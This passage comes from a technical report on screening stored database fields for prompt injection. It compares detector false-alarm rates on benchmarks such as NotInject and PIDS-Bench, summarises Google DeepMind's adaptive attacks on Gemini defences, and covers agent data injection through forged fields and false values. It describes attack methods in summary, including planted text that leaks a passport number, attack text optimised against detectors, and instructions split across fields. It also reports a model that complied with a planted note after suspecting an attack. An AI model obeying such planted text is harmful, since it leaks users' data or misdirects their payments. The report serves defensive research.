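| Flagged by both detectors | 8.55 on average | about 100 | about 8% |

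Precision rises almost ninetyfold, and the share of attacks caught falls only from 90% to 85.5%. However, the gain in precision depends heavily on the two detectors making independent errors. The second detector sees only fields that the first flagged, and many of the harmless ones will contain wording that triggers both. If the second detector flags a tenth of the harmless fields it sees instead of a hundredth, precision is about 0.8%. If it flags half, precision is 0.17%, and the second detector adds very little.

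Detectors trained on similar data probably share many of their mistakes, so an operator should measure the second detector's false-positive rate on harmless fields that the first has flagged, rather than on a random sample. A classifier and a known-answer test probably share fewer mistakes than two classifiers do, but the operator would have to check this.

### Two hundred fields in one answer

In the earlier example, a query that returned 50 harmless fields had a 39% chance of at least one false alarm at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a query returns 200 harmless text fields, the chance is higher even at a rate of 0.5%:

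1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

A wrapper that withholds the whole result when the detector flags one field would interrupt most of these queries. The detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 20,000 fields for the wrapper to interrupt only 1% of them.

The formula assumes that each result is independent, but a detector usually gives the same text the same score every time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the same 5,000 rows in a table of a million would trigger a false alarm whenever a query returned them. This makes the problem easier to fix, because once a reviewer has cleared a row, the application can store that decision and skip checking the row until its text or the detector changes.

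### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

These calculations use a single false-positive rate, but the rate varies greatly with the text. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure false alarms on harmless text that contains words common in attacks. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, then calculated for each word:

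rank difference = rank in ordinary prompts − rank in attacks

The most frequent word has rank 1, so a word with a large positive difference is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with injections. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three. After people reviewed the sentences, the set had 339 texts, and any flag on them is a false alarm.

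Li and Liu also tested the detectors on attacks and ordinary harmless texts from other benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o, simply asked | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
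| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard 1 and the deepset detector flagged almost everything, so their high detection rates are little evidence that they can tell attacks from harmless text. Llama Guard 3 raised only one false alarm on NotInject, but it missed most attacks. A detector that never flagged anything would have got a perfect score on NotInject.

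These results are from 2024, and newer models do better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one suspicious word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. But these are all general safety models, so a low rate may again mean that they do not screen for injections.

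### How PIGuard reduces over-defence

Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard, is a DeBERTa classifier trained on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. They and two colleagues presented it as PIGuard at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *InjecGuard* describes PIGuard as the maintained successor, with the same architecture.

After the detector's first round of training, software feeds it every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, and the developers add these texts to the training data and retrain the detector from scratch.

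This reduced false alarms on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%. False alarms on ordinary text fell from 18.6% to 14.3%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Retraining from scratch was important, because the existing model still flagged 31.9% of NotInject when the developers only fine-tuned it on the new texts.

In *PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim a 30.4% improvement over the best earlier model. The paper's 2024 version gives 30.8%, which is a relative gain. Average accuracy over the three kinds of text rose by about 20 percentage points, from 63.8% to 83.5%.

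The improvement on NotInject probably overstates what an operator would see. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training texts and the test, using the same prompt, so the detector had been trained on sentences very similar to those in the test. The smaller improvement on ordinary text is a better guide. A false-alarm rate of 14.3% would still mean 143,000 false flags per million harmless fields. Li and Liu caution that NotInject may underestimate over-defence in specialised domains such as healthcare and finance.

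### Seven detectors on PIDS-Bench

PIDS-Bench, a larger benchmark, measures false alarms on texts that real people wrote as well as on texts made for the test. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, started from 35,000 texts, about half of them attacks, which they divided into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. They then added harder test sets:

- **Harmless look-alikes.** These 1,472 texts discuss security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models without trying to manipulate a model. Shire and Kim selected 872 by topic from three public collections of prompts and conversations, and wrote the other 600 for the test.
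- **Disguised attacks.** These 405 attacks from the main test contain look-alike characters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters.
- **Specialised subjects.** The 2,000 medical, legal, financial and programming texts are half harmless and half attacks.
- **Unusual formats.** Software reformatted 333 harmless texts and 333 attacks in three ways each. It put them inside JSON (a common data format), surrounded them with other text, or added an opening that resembles a developer's instructions.

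A further set of 2,297 texts, nearly all from the main test, checks whether detectors miss particular kinds of attack.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on their own data. The simplest uses logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, and the others are DistilBERT and DeBERTa classifiers. They trained each one five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They also tested four published detectors without further training. All the figures below use a threshold of 0.5 or the published model's default classification.

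F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate (TPR) into one number, 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR). A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| Detector | F1 on the main test | Look-alikes flagged, outside sources | Look-alikes flagged, written for the test | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless texts in unusual formats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 96.5% | 79.2% |
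| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 98.8% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 98.7% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 90.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 32.4% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 48.4% | 22.2% |

The DeBERTa model flagged 1.2% of harmless texts in the main test, but nearly a third of the harmless texts from outside sources that resembled malicious instructions. Its F1 of 0.988 does not reflect these false alarms because the main test contains few such texts.

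Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.9% of the attacks in the main test, compared with 97.5% in Meta's private test. Meta designed it to flag explicit attempts to override instructions, which make up only 29% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench. The low score therefore seems to result as much from differing definitions of an attack as from a weakness in the model.

Shire and Kim conclude that training specifically on injections causes over-defence. The average over all look-alikes supports this for their own detectors, but ProtectAI, which is also an injection detector, had the lowest false-positive rate of all on the look-alikes from outside sources, so the training data may matter more than whether a detector specialises in injections.

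The training data for the three new detectors contained the same kinds of disguise as the test, so the high detection rates for disguised attacks measure only how well the detectors handle familiar disguises.

The detectors failed in different ways on specialised subjects. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks in the programming texts and flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones. On legal texts it caught 99.2% of attacks but flagged about 25% of harmless texts, a rate that varied widely between training runs. The word-frequency detector also flagged 25% of the harmless legal texts. Averaging over the four subjects would hide both problems, so an operator with technical and legal tickets should test a detector on each type separately.

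The unusual formats matter for databases because applications often pass query results to a model as JSON. DeBERTa flagged 72% of harmless look-alikes when they were put inside JSON, and adding an opening that resembled a developer's instructions raised the rate to 92%. The look-alikes were already difficult texts, but an operator should still run the detector on both the plain stored value and the formatted result to see how much the format changes the score.

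A simple set of keyword patterns had a similar weakness. It caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9% of the look-alikes. In the word-frequency detector, the words that counted most towards an attack included "tool", "internal", "system" and "instructions", which are all common in support tickets. One harmless request for help making a legal research tool resist manipulation scored 0.85.

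### From test sets to tickets

The look-alike rates do not apply to a whole ticket table, because few tickets discuss such subjects. If the DeBERTa model behaved as it did in the benchmark, it would flag about 1.8% of all tickets at a shop where 2% discuss them, and about 7.3% at a software company where 20% do. The 2% and 20% are illustrative, and an operator could estimate the real share by reading a few hundred tickets.

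Shire and Kim also calculated precision at different base rates. For DeBERTa, it was 89% with one attack in ten texts, 43% with one in 100 and 7% with one in 1,000. With ten attacks in a million texts, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.08%, close to the result of the first calculation in this section.

A more basic obstacle to applying these benchmarks to stored text is that whether a request is an injection depends on where it appears. PIDS-Bench takes many of its harmless texts from Alpaca, the collection of ordinary tasks for LLMs that Chen and colleagues planted in documents as injections. Both choices are reasonable, because a request to write a poem is harmless when a user types it to a chatbot but is an injection when it appears in a delivery note that a model reads for someone else. A detector trained to accept such requests in a chat may therefore miss them in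 a database, even if it does well on PIDS-Bench.

### Training on harmless look-alikes

The obvious remedy for over-defence is to add harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data. Shire and Kim wrote 419 such examples, added them, and retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT.

| Harmless look-alikes flagged | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
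| Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From outside sources | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The added texts almost eliminated false alarms on test texts of the same style. On text from outside sources, they made no measurable difference to DeBERTa. DistilBERT improved somewhat there, but this could be chance, as there were only five training runs. F1 on the main test hardly changed, and F1 on specialised subjects fell slightly for both models.

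Adding 100, 200 or 300 texts gave similar results on outside text. This suggests that a few hundred more would not help, although 419 texts are a small part of a training set of 27,093, and Shire and Kim did not try adding thousands. They also did not try look-alikes taken from the outside sources. An operator would most want to see that experiment, because it corresponds to training on a company's own tickets.

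The outside texts differ from the others partly in form. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of texts that told a model to play a role, imagine a situation or run something, compared with 24.7% of the rest. The source still mattered after Shire and Kim allowed for this difference. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the texts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly, a collection of instructions. The training data included paraphrased texts from Dolly but not from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which may explain part of the gap.

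Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) are more optimistic in *CAPTURE*. They trained a detector on attacks and harmless texts they had generated for particular application contexts. They report large reductions in both missed attacks and false alarms on their own test data, and good results on other benchmarks. The PIDS-Bench results are a reason to give the other benchmarks more weight than their own test data.

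For a company that trains its own detector, the safest examples of harmless text that resembles an attack are real tickets that an earlier version of the detector flagged by mistake. Asking an LLM to write imitation tickets is easier, but the detector may then learn to recognise the LLM's style.

### Why a good ranking can be useless at a threshold

A detector can rank attacks above most harmless texts and still have no usable threshold. If 20 of 1,000 harmless texts score higher than every attack and the other 980 score lower than every attack, the AUC (the chance that an attack outscores a harmless text) is 0.98. But an operator who can accept a false-positive rate of only 1% can flag at most 10 of the harmless texts, so the threshold has to be higher than every attack's score, and the detector catches no attacks.

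The DeBERTa model in PIDS-Bench has a mild form of this problem. On the main test, it has an AUC of 0.998 and catches 98.4% of attacks at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts. In one training run, however, 32.1% of all the look-alikes scored at least 0.9 and 62.8% scored at most 0.1, so moving the threshold around the middle of the scale changes little. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds. Among those that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate on outside look-alikes averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and was slightly higher for the other two detectors.

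In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda compared detectors by the share of attacks they catch at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They trained their detectors on 694 texts, only 190 of them harmless, and repeated the training with three different samples. One of their three test sets consists of harmful requests rather than injections. The other two are closer to the problem here: Qualifire, which has 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless texts, and a set that combines 339 attacks from another collection with the 339 NotInject texts.

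| Detector | AUC, Qualifire | Attacks caught at 1% false positives, Qualifire | AUC, NotInject set | Attacks caught at 1% false positives, NotInject set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.743 | 3.8% | 0.923 | 23.2% |
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 0.803 | 6.3% | 0.647 | 1.4% |
| RoBERTa | 0.840 | 10.0% | 0.834 | 11.1% |
| RoBERTa with structural signals | 0.812 | 11.8% | 0.762 | 27.9% |
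| DeBERTa | 0.815 | 9.8% | 0.878 | 35.2% |

On Qualifire, no detector in the table caught more than 12% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, even when its AUC was above 0.8. On the NotInject set, the word-frequency detector had the highest AUC, but DeBERTa caught more attacks. These results are uncertain because 1% of 339 harmless texts is only three texts, and DeBERTa's detection rate varied greatly across the three training samples. The detectors were also trained on very little data, which makes them weaker than a carefully trained product.

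An off-the-shelf detector's performance also depends on the test. ProtectAI's classifier, running inside the LLM Guard toolkit, caught 33.3% of the Qualifire attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the trained models in the table, but it caught 0.3% on the NotInject set.

Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration is to blame, meaning that the scores do not match the true probability of an attack. They did not test this, and it cannot explain the detection rates in the table. The usual recalibration methods stretch or compress the scores without changing their order, and the share of attacks caught at a given false-positive rate depends only on that order. Shire and Kim recalibrated their DeBERTa model by dividing its logits by a constant. This halved the calibration error, but the model flagged 38.25% of the look-alikes at a threshold of 0.5, the same share as before. Better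 calibrated scores help people interpret a flag, but reducing these errors requires a detector that ranks the texts differently.

### What structural signals add

The structural signals in the table come from a set of written rules that Akinrele and Gowda call the Instruction Boundary Violation Score. Each rule checks for a way of claiming authority over the model, and each match adds points to the score.

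| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the model to drop or replace earlier instructions | 3.6 |
| Imitates a message from the developer or system | 3.1 |
| Asks for encoding or other ways to avoid detection | 2.8 |
| Tells the model to misuse a tool | 1.8 |
| Gives the model a new role | 1.2 |

Some combinations earn extra points. A text that tells the model to drop its instructions and encode a secret gets 3.6 + 2.8, plus 2.0 for the combination, or 8.4 in total. Texts that merely discuss prompt injection or security research lose points unless they contain one of the stronger signals. A logistic regression then combines the signals with RoBERTa's probability.

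On the NotInject set, this raised RoBERTa's detection rate at 1% false positives from 11.1% to 27.9% but lowered the AUC, probably because the signals improved the ranking among the highest-scoring texts and worsened it elsewhere. On Qualifire, the gain was less than two percentage points. With so few harmless texts and training samples, only the NotInject gain is large enough to be interesting.

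Adding simpler signals can make a detector worse. When Akinrele and Gowda added keyword flags to the word-frequency detector, its detection rate on the NotInject set fell from 23.2% to 1.1%, because the harmless texts in that set contain the words that trigger such flags. Adding the structural score as well barely improved the rate.

The rules are probably more useful to reviewers than to the detector. A reviewer who sees that a ticket matched the rule for imitating the developer can check the matching passage first, whereas a score of 0.93 alone doesn't show where to look.

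### A threshold for each column

A single threshold for the whole database works poorly because company names and support tickets have very different normal scores. Shire and Kim suggest choosing thresholds by the source or format of a text, but have not tested this. They warn that an attacker could exploit a format-based threshold by changing the text's format. Setting a threshold for each column largely avoids this problem because the application decides which column a value goes into, though an attacker can still target the column with the weakest check.

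The number of old records in a column limits how strict its threshold can be. With 5,000 old tickets and a target false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the threshold should lie just below the 25th-highest score. For a target of 0.1%, only five tickets determine the threshold, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.03% and 0.23%.

The thresholds have to be recalculated whenever the detector changes. In Shire and Kim's five training runs of DeBERTa, which used the same data and settings, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A detector using a threshold copied from an earlier version could flag far too much or almost nothing.

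Suppose a company receives 20,000 new company names and 5,000 tickets a day. Company names rarely look like instructions, so a low threshold might flag only 0.01% of them, or two a day. Tickets might need a high threshold to keep the rate at 1%, or 50 a day. The high threshold will miss more attacks, and tickets give attackers the most room to write, so labelling and restricted permissions matter most there.

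### The cost of review

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds per flag and costs $30 an hour. For the database with one million fields and ten attacks, the costs would be:

| Detectors | Flags | Review time | Cost | Cost per attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | about 10,009 | 83 hours | $2,500 | $280 |
| Both, with independent errors | about 109 | 54 minutes | $27 | $3 |
| Both, if the second repeats half of the false alarms | about 5,009 | 42 hours | $1,250 | $150 |

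Even the cost in the first row may be affordable for a single scan of old records, especially if one serious theft would cost far more than $2,500. Reviewers can also save time by grouping flags with nearly identical text, as Khodayari and colleagues did.

After that, the daily work is much smaller. If 2,000 new fields arrive each day at the same rates, the first detector produces about 20 false flags, which take ten minutes to review. But an attack arrives only once every 50 days on average, so the reviewer dismisses about 1,000 harmless flags for each attack. Few people would read the thousandth flag as carefully as the first. A reviewer who overlooks one in ten flagged attacks reduces the overall detection rate from 90% to 81%. An operator can measure how often reviewers miss attacks by occasionally adding a harmless test injection to the review queue.

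Akinrele and Gowda mention another way to save time: letting the detector decide clear cases and sending only uncertain ones to a person or a stronger model. This works if the detector's mistakes have middling scores. The DeBERTa model in PIDS-Bench made many of its mistakes with scores above 0.9, so this arrangement would block those harmless texts without review. High-scoring flags need review too, at least until the operator knows how many of them come from customers' ordinary requests.

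## Evasion: adaptive attacks and false data without instructions

A high threshold or a narrow definition of an attack reduces false alarms but makes it easier to get planted text past a detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector to try to evade it. Attackers can also plant a false fact without an instruction, which most of the detectors described so far were not designed to find.

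### Why detectors miss planted text

A signature list finds only the wording it contains, so a paraphrase or a sentence in another language can pass. The operator can add phrases, match synonyms, or translate each field into one language before scanning. Synonym matching quadrupled the false alarms on NotInject in Munirathinam's tests. Translation adds a model call and a delay for every field, and it may replace odd wording with ordinary wording, so the original needs a scan too.

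A detector and a model can also receive different versions of the same field. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) call such differences between software tools, people and models a "perception gap". A person can't see white text on a white page, but a program that extracts the page's text will pass it to the model. In a support system, a text-only detector would miss words in a screenshot that a model that processes images could read.

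The remedy is to convert each value to one standard form and give the detector and the model that same form. For screenshots this requires character recognition, which takes time and makes mistakes. Replacing look-alike characters can also damage foreign names and product codes. Developers can train a classifier on disguised text instead, but the PIDS-Bench results show only that this works for familiar disguises.

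An attacker who controls several fields can split an instruction among them, which is a reason to scan the assembled text at query time. Scanning every combination in advance is impractical, since 1,000 fields already make 499,500 pairs. A flag on the assembled text doesn't show which field caused it. The software can look for the cause by removing one field at a time and rescanning, but this takes 20 extra scans for a result with 20 fields.

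Classifiers do worst on text unlike their training examples. Developers can search for attacks that the current detector misses and add them to the training data, as DataSentinel did. Each round takes computing time and requires new thresholds, and the detector still learns only from the attacks that the search found. Another option is to run two different kinds of detector and act on a flag from either, but this adds false alarms. If each detector flags a different 1% of harmless fields, together they flag 2%.

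### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Attackers can also adapt to a defence by trial and error. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* measures how much this helps them. Google DeepMind created conversations that included a user's passport number, in which the user asked Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar event containing planted text. An attack succeeded if the defence did not identify it and Gemini tried to write the passport number into the event, where the attacker could read it.

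DeepMind tested eight defences. Four changed the text that Gemini received, for example by adding a warning after the calendar event. The other four were detectors, one of them a perplexity filter. The remaining three used a model as the judge:

- The **retrieved-data classifier** is a separate model that reads the retrieved text and Gemini's reply. It reports an attack if the reply seems to follow instructions in the text.
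- The **user-instruction classifier** reads the user's request and Gemini's reply, but not the retrieved text. It reports an attack if the reply makes little sense as a response to the request.
- In **self-reflection**, Gemini itself judges the retrieved text and its own possible reply.

The retrieved-data classifier needs Gemini's reply, so an operator could not use it to scan fields when customers submit them or in a nightly batch. It could still stop a harmful action if the application runs the check before acting on the reply.

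Three programs wrote the planted texts. For the fixed attacks, DeepMind optimised the texts against Gemini without a defence and then switched the defence on. For the adapted attacks, it optimised them with the defence already in place. The table gives the success rate of the best text from any of the programs, measured on conversations the programs had not used.

| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adapted attack |
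|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | 0.4% | 3.0% |

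Adapting the attacks to the defence made the best attack stronger against six of the eight defences. The retrieved-data classifier was one of the two exceptions. Adapting raised one program's success rate against it from 0.4% to 14.8%, but lowered the other two programs' rates from 68.2% to 5.0% and from 37.6% to 10.8%. DeepMind suspects that in such cases the defence gave the programs poor feedback, so they searched badly. A real attacker could use whichever text works, so 68.2% is a better estimate of the classifier's weakness than 14.8%.

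False alarms further limit some of these detectors. DeepMind set the perplexity filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts, a rate it considers high, and the best attack still got through almost every time. It also tested an attention-based detector using the small open model Gemma 2 9B. At one threshold, this detector caught 87% of the attacks from one program and 69% from another, but it also flagged 10% of harmless texts.

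The user-instruction classifier did best, probably because the planted text never reaches it and so can't mislead it directly. DeepMind cautions that the classifiers and the warning probably suit this simple test, in which the attacker wants one extra action, and may do worse against more complex attacks. It also found that the same defences often gave opposite results on Gemini 1.5, so an operator should repeat such tests whenever the model changes.

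DeepMind did not simulate rate limits or monitoring, so the programs had an advantage that somebody using a web form may lack. Finding the best adapted text against the retrieved-data classifier took about 12,500 queries, and an operator would probably notice that many strange tickets. But an attacker who knows which public detector a company uses can practise on a private copy at low cost. DeepMind spent less than $10 to produce a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

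### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

A detector's score on a fixed test set is an average over texts whose writers usually weren't trying to beat that detector. An attacker needs only one text that works. If a detector catches 950 of 1,000 test attacks, its miss rate is 5%, but anyone who has one of the 50 missed texts can get past the detector every time until it changes.

DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When DeepMind optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the most effective attack text succeeded in 94.6% of the calendar conversations and 53.6% of the email conversations. DeepMind acknowledges that it would have overestimated the model's robustness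 without these further tests.

The gap between 18% and 94.6% somewhat exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the lower figure is an average over many texts and the higher is for the best text in a single scenario. But attackers choose their best text, so the higher figure is more relevant to an operator facing a determined attacker. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the best program's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%, which is a good reason to combine defences.

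Even crude adaptation can help an attacker. In another of DeepMind's tests, 100 rounds of small automatic changes raised the success rate of a weak attack text on new conversations from 4% to 32%.

A useful evaluation therefore gives the tester full knowledge of the detector, a private copy of it and a stated number of attempts. It should report the best result from both fixed and adapted attacks, with the false-positive rate at the same threshold. This takes much more work than running a benchmark. A failed attempt is also only weak evidence of safety, because the search for attacks may have been poor, as it apparently was with the retrieved-data classifier.

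### False values and forged authors

A stored value can do harm without containing an instruction. *SPA* (2026) mentions a bank account number chosen by an attacker. The agent follows the user's plan exactly but sends the money to the wrong account.

An instruction detector has nothing to find in a false value that contains no instructions. A classifier would need to pick out one false account number among thousands that look the same. Breitinger and colleagues point out that DataSentinel, by design, cannot flag a false statement, because the statement does not distract the model from its task.

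In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a more elaborate version, called agent data injection. Agents receive some data that the application produces, such as a comment's author or a record's number, and some that strangers write, such as the comment's text. In this attack, a stranger writes text that imitates the application's data, and the model confuses the two. It may, for example, attribute the stranger's comment to a trusted employee.

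Suppose I is the developer's and user's instructions, T is the trusted data, U is the untrusted text and A is what the attacker adds to U. The two kinds of attack then have these effects:

instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

agent data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In the first case, the model responds as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In the second, it still does the user's task but responds as if the application had verified the attacker's text. Escaping special characters does not reliably prevent this either, because an LLM only estimates where one field ends and the next begins.

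Choi and colleagues first tested six models from 2025 on questions about JSON records. The models gave the attacker's value in 31.3% to 43.3% of the tests. The team then tested a GPT-5.2 agent on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, using 935 existing instruction attacks and 108 new false-data attacks.

| Measure | Instruction attacks | False-data attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without an added defence | 0.2% | 49.1% |
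| Flagged by Prompt Guard 2 | 326 of 935 | 0 of 108 |

The 0.2% offers only limited reassurance, because the instruction attacks were a fixed set that model developers have had years to study. The zero in the other column is more informative. The texts in that column contained no attempt to override instructions, so lowering Prompt Guard 2's threshold would probably add false alarms without catching many of the attacks.

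Checking the agent's actions did not help much either. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 false-data attacks. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of them. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, so its actions looked normal.

The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack works. Choi said his team had not heard of any fix, released or planned. There was no public report of anyone using the method in a real attack. An attacker must know how the application formats the data it passes to the model. This is easy to learn for an open-source tool and harder for a company's private help desk, though many applications use similar formats.

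### When models accept planted claims

Breitinger and colleagues consider investigators who use LLMs to search seized computers. A suspect may have written much of the text there and has a motive to mislead investigators. The paper distinguishes false claims, which mislead a reader, from instructions, which a reader obeys. The same sentence can be either, depending on who reads it. A person would treat a note that a file is irrelevant as a claim to check, while an LLM might treat it as an order to skip the file.

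In one experiment, a disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note stating that the animals were triceratopses. When the investigator asked for pictures classified as rhinos, the small model Gemma 4 12B answered that there were none and cited the note. This was a single run, and the note also contained an instruction to disregard the earlier label, so the result does not isolate the effect of a false claim. The software connecting the model to the evidence passed on only text, not the photographs. With access to the photographs, the model detected that the note contradicted them. The same access did not fix the problem for the other model the team tried.

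Another run tested whether a planted note could make the model contact an outside server. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the note was an attack, but the model still complied. A guard that recognises an attack in its reasoning is therefore useful only if software acts on its verdict. Larger models followed the notes less often, and none of the tests used a leading commercial model.

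There is also good evidence that planted claims often fail. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, asked eight models to find security flaws in 100 pieces of code. Some versions contained false comments, such as claims that a security team had already approved the code. These comments changed detection rates by −5% to +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Elaborate deceptions worked no better than simple ones.

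However, Thornton did not adapt the comments to the models. *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments tailored to the code consistently suppressed correct reports of flaws. In tests by the internet company Cloudflare, several leading models largely resisted false comments, but one weaker model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that burying malicious code in a very large file was more effective than any comment.

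A code reviewer can compare a comment with the code beside it. Thornton suggests that this is why models resist false comments in code review but are easier to sway in tasks that depend on judgement, such as reviewing scientific papers. The rhinoceros experiment fits this explanation, though it is only one case. When a model reads support tickets, it often has nothing to compare a claim with. If a customer writes that a manager promised a refund, the model can check this only if it has access to the manager's notes.

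Giving the model independent evidence seems more promising than removing suspicious claims. In Thornton's tests, adding the findings of a conventional code scanner raised detection to 96.9% and recovered 47% of the flaws the models had missed. Removing all code comments made weaker models worse, because it also removed helpful context.

### What provenance records and column rules can still catch

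A provenance record shows where a value came from, such as which account wrote it, through which form and when. It can expose a forged author because the login system, not the author, supplies the name. If a comment's text seems to come from an employee but the author column contains a customer's account, the column is right. The application can display the author directly from that column beside the model's summary, so the reader doesn't depend on the model's interpretation.

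Choi and colleagues tested several defences that protect trusted data or limit how an agent uses untrusted data.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random characters added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules that limit each tool call (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of data sources (CaMeL) | 0% | 36.5% |

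The application adds a new random code to every field name and tells the model to trust only names with that code, which makes it hard for an attacker to imitate a field. In the simpler questions about JSON records, this reduced attack success to 3.0% or less. With agents, the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a payment in a series it was adding up. An operator can avoid a wrong total by having the database calculate it, because a payment that exists only in a comment's text is not a row in the payments table.

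Strict tracking, a form of taint tracking, stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. Without the tracking, 25.0% of attacks succeeded despite CaMeL's separation of two models, because the model that read the untrusted text extracted false values and passed them on. A company can apply the idea more narrowly, with less loss of function, for example by letting an agent pay only accounts listed in a table that only finance staff can edit. This rule blocks payment to an unlisted account named in a ticket, however convincing the ticket is.

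Column rules can also remove the punctuation that makes false data look like a field. When Choi and colleagues removed these characters from all untrusted fields, attack success on JSON records fell to 0–3.0%. But the share of harmless questions answered correctly also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72%, because links and file paths no longer worked. Applying the rule only to names and other short columns would avoid most of this damage, but would leave long text fields unprotected.

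Type rules and provenance records cannot establish whether a well-formed value from a known author is true. A false account number of the right length passes a type rule, and a new supplier has no number on file to compare it with. Provenance records can also mislead if an attacker has taken over an employee's account, or if a bulk import lists the employee who uploaded the file as the author of every row.

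When a claim would lead to an action, the application can require confirmation from a column that customers cannot edit. A refund would then depend on a manager's entry in the order record, not on the customer's account of a phone call. No such column exists for a review that falsely says a book has missing pages. The application can only tell the model that the review is one customer's statement and have the summary attribute the claim to that customer.
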